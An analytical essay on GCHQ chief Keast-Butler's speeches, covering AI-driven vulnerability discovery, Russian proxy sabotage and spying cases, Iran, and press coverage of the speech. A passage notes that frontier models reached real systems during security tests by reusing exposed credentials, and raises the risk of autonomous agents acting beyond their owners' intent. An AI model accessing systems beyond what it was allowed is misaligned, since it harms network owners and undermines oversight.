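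By 2026 AI systems were also good at finding flaws in software. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* explains that this helps both developers trying to fix the flaws and attackers trying to exploit them. In June the Five Eyes warned that the most advanced AI could transform cyber operations within months rather than years.

The early results were better than that warning might suggest. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had since issued patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Attacks may still rise, because a patch protects only the people who install it, and attackers can study it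 to learn which flaw it repairs.

In November 2026 the NCSC told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical national infrastructure within two years, and said that China was probably the best equipped to carry one out, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). Keast-Butler had not made this connection between China and hostile AI in Birmingham. In December the NCSC published a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

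Almost every misuse of AI she listed was an old crime that AI made easier. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly judges that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but "highly likely" to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

### AI in the 2026 lecture

Keast-Butler returned to AI in a speech at Bletchley Park in May 2026, calling it "an unstoppable force with great opportunity" and then "a force with risks". She described more sophisticated agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and said the latest models were "rapidly unearthing fault lines" in technology that society relies on every day. As AI became more autonomous, she said, everyone had "an intergenerational duty to harness and secure it for good". This was the closest she came in either speech to discussing control of AI, and she did not say what should happen if an autonomous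 system did something its owners had not intended.

She also announced "new partnerships with frontier AI labs", the companies that build the most advanced models, without naming any. In 2024 she had talked about companies in general and about involving them earlier. The change makes sense because by 2026 a few private firms had tools for finding software flaws, and these tools were too important for a signals intelligence agency to ignore.

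Her main announcement was that GCHQ had developed a blueprint for a national cyber defence capability that would "hardwire" AI agents into defences working at machine speed. Two years earlier she had used the same verb for putting safety into AI. Using AI in the country's defences depends on that safety, since an agent with access to a power company's network would itself be worth attacking.

The Stack noted how few details she gave. Briefing material added that the agents would detect and flag threats to critical infrastructure, airlines and telecoms firms, and that the system should be operational within five years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Chief Urges Action as AI Reshapes Cyber Threats*. A month earlier, in April, the UK Government had invited AI companies to help build systems that would find vulnerabilities and deal with them autonomously, faster than any person could.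 That plan was bolder, because an agent that only flags a threat leaves a human to decide what to do about it.

According to Martin, Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, argued in September 2026 that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. A criminal loses little if an AI agent crashes the victim's computers, but a hospital that gives an agent control of its own network could cause the outage it was trying to prevent.

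The five-year timetable is harder to defend because it runs from May 2026 to 2031, while the NCSC expects an AI-powered attack on infrastructure by late 2028. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Jon Abbott, who runs the security company ThreatAware, called the five-year horizon startling and told organisations to close the gaps in their basic controls now. These controls include multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and organisations can adopt them without waiting for GCHQ.

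## What did she say about Russia, and how was the speech reported?

Keast-Butler said that Russia had moved from tolerating hackers to "nurturing and inspiring" them, and that in some cases it was "seemingly co-ordinating physical attacks against the West". British courts have since convicted people in the two cases she most likely had in mind, which supports her claim about physical attacks. Evidence about the hackers came later, from other investigations. At the time, most news reports led with China, and some headlines about Russia were much less cautious than she was.

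### Her words on Russia

"Before, Russia simply created the right environments for these groups to operate," she said. This meant leaving hackers alone as long as they attacked foreigners. The NCSC had already accused Russia of this, and The Record's *UK 'increasingly concerned' about Russian intelligence links to hacktivists* (2024) repeated the NCSC's phrase, the "tacit consent of the Russian State". Her new point was that the Russian intelligence services were now taking an active part.

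Keast-Butler stated as fact that Russia was "nurturing and inspiring" hacking groups, but she gave no example of a group it had helped. The phrase is vague and could mean providing money, tools and lists of targets, or little more than praise. She was more careful about violence, calling the surveillance and sabotage operations "suspected" and qualifying the claim about physical attacks with "in some cases" and "seemingly".

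In the published text, Russia is nurturing the hackers "and, in some cases," seemingly co-ordinating attacks. American Rhetoric's transcript from the audio has no "and", so a listener could have thought that the hackers were co-ordinating them. The Record took her to mean the intelligence services and the proxy groups together. The published version probably gives her intended meaning, because the rest of the passage is about what Russia does. Either way, she moved from hackers to saboteurs within a sentence as if they were the same people, although in the British cases they mostly were not.

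She called the Russian threat "acute and globally pervasive" and said Putin still wanted to subjugate the population of Ukraine. She added that GCHQ was strengthening Ukraine's cyber capabilities and exposing Putin's growing reliance on China, North Korea and Iran.

### The Leyton arson and the Bulgarian spies

Keast-Butler named no cases, but two were already before the courts. One involved physical surveillance and the other sabotage, the two activities she listed. The defendants had not yet stood trial, and contempt of court law restricts what anyone can say publicly about a pending case in England. That may be one reason for the words "suspected" and "seemingly".

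The sabotage case began on 20 March 2024 with a warehouse fire on an industrial estate in Leyton, east London. The warehouse held humanitarian aid and Starlink satellite equipment bound for Ukraine. Dylan Earl, a drug dealer from Leicestershire, had contacted the Wagner Group on the messaging app Telegram and offered to carry out missions. Wagner is a Russian mercenary organisation that Britain has banned as a terrorist group. Earl brought in Jake Reeves, who recruited three more men. One of them poured fuel on the doors and lit it while another livestreamed the fire to Earl. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, the three recruits did not know they were working for Wagner.

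Earl and Reeves pleaded guilty and became the first people convicted under the National Security Act 2023. A jury convicted the three recruits of aggravated arson and acquitted another man of it. In October 2025 the judge sentenced Earl to 17 years in prison, Reeves to 12 and the recruits to between seven and nine. Earl had also plotted to burn down a restaurant and a wine shop in Mayfair and kidnap their owner, a critic of the Russian state.

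Counter Terrorism Policing's *Group convicted after Russian-ordered arson attack in London* quotes Commander Dominic Murphy calling the case a "clear example" of an organisation linked to the Russian state using proxies. But the co-ordination was loose. BBC News' *Men jailed over arson attack for Russia on Ukrainian business in London* reported that Earl earned less than he expected because he went ahead before his handler approved the attack. Prosecutors also did not pursue a charge that Earl had assisted a foreign intelligence service, although Reeves admitted agreeing to accept a benefit from one.

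The surveillance case was closer to traditional espionage. Orlin Roussev, a Bulgarian living in Great Yarmouth, took instructions from Jan Marsalek, an Austrian fugitive who acted as a go-between for Russian intelligence. Roussev passed the work to five other Bulgarians. CPS's *Members of Russian spy ring jailed for more than 50 years* (2025) describes six operations between August 2020 and February 2023. Members of the group followed Christo Grozev through Austria, Spain and Montenegro. Grozev, an investigative journalist, had helped uncover Russian links to the 2018 Salisbury poisoning. One member sat next to another journalist, Roman Dobrokhotov, on a flight to Berlin and saw him type his phone PIN.

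Their last operation had the clearest military purpose. They planned to park cars near an American base in Stuttgart, where they believed Ukrainian soldiers were training, and use devices called IMSI catchers to collect the details of mobile phones inside. Russia could have used them to find the soldiers after they returned to Ukraine. Police arrested members of the group on 8 February 2023, the day the devices were due to start working.

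In *R v Roussev and others*, the judge, Hilliard (2025), found that the defendants had acted for money. Roussev passed on more than €200,000 to his deputy, Biser Dzhambazov. Three of the six defendants admitted spying offences, and a jury convicted the other three. The six sentences ranged from just over five years to ten years and eight months. The same prosecution produced the ruling on what counts as "an enemy" that later caused a lot of trouble in the case against Cash and Berry.

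The two cases show that Russia and an organisation tied to it were using hired proxies for surveillance and sabotage in Britain, so Keast-Butler would no longer need to qualify that point with "seemingly". The cases are weaker evidence that the links were growing, because the Bulgarians started work in 2020, well before the change she described, and Marsalek was already giving them detailed orders. The defendants in both cases were not mainly hackers, although the Bulgarians' messages included discussion of supplying hacking software and manuals.

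### What has come out since

Other officials soon made the claim about violence more firmly. In October 2024 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said Russian agents had carried out "arson, sabotage and more dangerous actions" (Davis, 2024, *Russian spies plotting to cause ‘mayhem’ on streets of UK and Europe*). In May 2025 Richard Horne told CYBERUK that there was a "direct connection" between Russian cyber attacks and physical threats to Britain. He said attackers could use cyber means to scout and select physical targets, but would not reveal operational details (The Record, 2025, *UK spies see ‘direct connection’ between Russian cyberattacks and sabotage plots*). Keast-Butler had only implied this link between hackers and saboteurs, and Horne did not give the public a way to check it either.

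In July 2024, two months after her speech, incendiary parcels caught fire at DHL sites in Birmingham and Leipzig, and there was a third incident near Warsaw. Lithuania's national security adviser blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and other Western officials agreed. Investigators believed the parcels were a trial run for attacks on cargo flights to North America. If they were right, the danger was greater than any she had described in her speech.

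Keast-Butler no longer hedged in her May 2026 lecture at Bletchley Park, where she said GCHQ was countering "reckless sabotage and assassination attempts", according to The Record's *Russia conducting daily attacks on UK 'from seabed to cyberspace'*. She also spoke of defending undersea cables and pipelines and disrupting the networks that smuggle sanctioned technology into Russia. In 2024 she had concentrated on proxy groups, which by 2026 were one part of a much broader campaign.

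The evidence about hackers is more mixed. Silicon UK's *UK Underestimates Threat Of Cyber-Attacks, Says NCSC Head* reported that in September 2024 the NCSC and nine allies described cyber attacks by a GRU unit. Western governments also blame the unit, 29155, for sabotage and assassination attempts. The allies said it relied on known cyber criminals as well as its own officers. In July 2025 Britain imposed sanctions on Unit 29155, two other units and 18 GRU officers. Those sanctions mostly concerned hackers employed by the state, so they do little to support a claim about proxies.

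Keast-Butler was right that Russian intelligence worked with hackers, but she probably made the change from creating "the right environments" for them to "nurturing and inspiring" them sound too recent and too clear-cut. In October 2024, when Britain imposed sanctions on 16 people linked to the Russian crime group Evil Corp, the National Crime Agency said that Russian intelligence had given the group hacking and espionage tasks against NATO countries before 2019. Russia was therefore doing more than creating "the right environments" years before her speech. In December 2025 American prosecutors alleged that the GRU had founded, funded and directed the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, a supposedly independent activist group. If so, "nurturing and inspiring" was too mild a description of Russia's role.

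### Iran

Keast-Butler named Iran alongside Russia as an immediate threat but gave much less detail about it. She said the media reported little about Iran's online capabilities, that it remained "aggressive in cyberspace", and that it was improving its espionage and its ability to disrupt or destroy systems. She warned against underestimating Iranian hackers, though they did not always use the most advanced methods. She named no attack or victim. Some of the strongest public evidence of an Iranian threat in Britain concerned physical threats. McCallum said in October 2024 that MI5 and the police had tackled 20 plots backed by Tehran since 2022, and that Iran, like Russia, was recruiting criminals to "do their dirty work", according to ABC News' *MI5 spy chief says Russia and Iran are behind a 'staggering' rise*. Keast-Butler discussed proxy groups only in relation to Russia.

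### Which country made the headlines

Reuters, the Press Association, the Financial Times and Computer Weekly led their reports with China. This was reasonable, because she had called China GCHQ's top priority, the payroll breach was a week old, and the government summoned the Chinese ambassador over the Hong Kong spying case on the day of the speech. AFP (2024) included her remarks in its story about the ambassador.

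These reports contained little about Russia. Holden and Pearson mentioned its "growing links" with proxy groups but left out sabotage and physical attacks. The Financial Times' *China poses ‘genuine and increasing cyber risk’ to UK, warns GCHQ head* referred only to "cyber threats" from Russia and Iran, and Computer Weekly omitted her comments on Russia. The best report was the Press Association's, published by LBC as *China poses ‘genuine and increasing’ cyber risk to UK, GCHQ chief warns* (2024), which covered all three countries and kept the word "seemingly".

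The Record, the Guardian and the Telegraph led with Russia. Alexander Martin's report in The Record is the most useful account of this part of the speech because he kept Keast-Butler's qualifications and explained the court cases behind them. But he wrote "cyber operations" where the published text has "cyber actors", and the word "hacktivists" in his headline was narrower than her "proxy groups", which included criminals.

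The Guardian's headline described Russia as "directing" hackers. That goes further than nurturing or inspiring them, because directing hackers means choosing their targets. The American allegations about the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn suggest that the headline may have been right about at least one group, but Keast-Butler had not said that Russia was directing hackers.

Coverage of the physical attacks was less accurate. Online.UA's headline, *Putin plotting ‘physical attacks’ on West with China's support, warns GCHQ chief*, differed from the speech in three ways. It named Putin personally, whereas Keast-Butler had talked about Russia and its intelligence services. The word "plotting" suggested attacks still to come, but she had described attacks that already seemed to be under way. The headline also said that China supported the attacks, when she had said only that Putin relied increasingly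 on China. The article itself, which cited the Telegraph as its source, quoted her more accurately, including the words "appears to be coordinating".

RBC-Ukraine's *Head of Britain's Intelligence service warns of Russia's plans for physical attacks* (2024) opened with the claim that Russia "is preparing a physical attack on Western countries". A reader could easily take this to mean a military strike. The known British cases, which involved a burnt warehouse and a group of paid spies, were serious crimes but a very different kind of danger.

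Hardly anyone reported her remarks on AI. Reuters, the Press Association, the Financial Times, Computer Weekly and The Record did not mention AI. Infosecurity Magazine mentioned it once, as a subject on which Britain wanted to work with China, and Sims mentioned it only as a theme of the conference. She spent more time on AI than on Iran, but she announced nothing new about it, and the NCSC had published a much more detailed assessment four months earlier.

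### Did China replace ransomware as the main threat?

The same five reports also left out ransomware, her first subject and the one most relevant to her audience. The technology news site The Register mentioned it, but described the speech as a "major U-turn" from ransomware to China. That is wrong, because she said ransomware "continues to be" the most serious cyber threat to British organisations.

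The NCSC had been saying much the same for years. In *Lindy Cameron at Cyber 2021, Chatham House* (2021), Lindy Cameron, then head of the NCSC, called ransomware "the most immediate danger to the UK". She also said that China's development over the next decade would "probably be the biggest single driver of our future cyber security". She saw no conflict between the two statements, explaining that most people and organisations would be attacked by criminals, not states.

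The Register had some reason to see a change. Keast-Butler said GCHQ "now" devoted more resources to China than to any other mission, which implies it had not always done so. But she did not say what GCHQ had cut to make room, and nothing in the speech suggests it was work on ransomware. She also treated ransomware and Russia as separate subjects, although they overlap. Lindy Cameron had said in 2021 that criminals in Russia and neighbouring countries were behind most of the devastating ransomware attacks on British targets, so the "environments" Russia provided directly harmed British firms.

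In October 2025, Keast-Butler again called ransomware the most acute threat, The Record reported, after a year of attacks on British companies including Marks & Spencer and the Co-op. She said the NCSC was handling four significant incidents a week.

Horne told the CYBERUK 2026 conference that hostile states were responsible for most of the nationally significant attacks on Britain, according to Computer Weekly. That category covers only the most serious incidents, so ransomware could still be the most likely danger for an ordinary business. But if British officials did shift their attention from criminals to states, Horne's statement is better evidence of it than anything Keast-Butler said in 2024. He was talking about several states, not just China.

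### Two quotations missing from the published text

The claim that China had "world-class" cyber capabilities and "intends to use them" appeared in at least two trade publications, in Sims's article and in National Technology News' *China is a ‘genuine and increasing’ cyber threat to UK*. Both articles also quoted Keast-Butler saying that the Chinese state was acting "in an increasingly assertive fashion on the world stage". In the published text, she calls China "an ever more assertive power".

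The two reports are so alike that they almost certainly had a common source. They attribute the same sentences to her in nearly the same order, then use several of the same quotations from Felicity Oswald. Both also quote Keast-Butler as promising to "combat and deter" cyber threats, where the published text has "deter and combat". Two reporters taking notes in the hall would be unlikely to reverse the same verbs independently. The most likely source is a press notice or advance extract based on an earlier draft, though neither publication mentions one.

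An early draft could also explain why she later remembered warning about the Chinese Communist Party, which the published text does not name. She may have been remembering words that she or her staff had cut. Both trade reports say she attributed the "world-class" capabilities to the party.

"Intends to use them" is the more doubtful of the two quotations. Sims put it in quotation marks but National Technology News did not, so it may have begun as a press officer's summary. It is also the more serious claim, because an intelligence chief needs stronger evidence to say what a government intends than what it can do.
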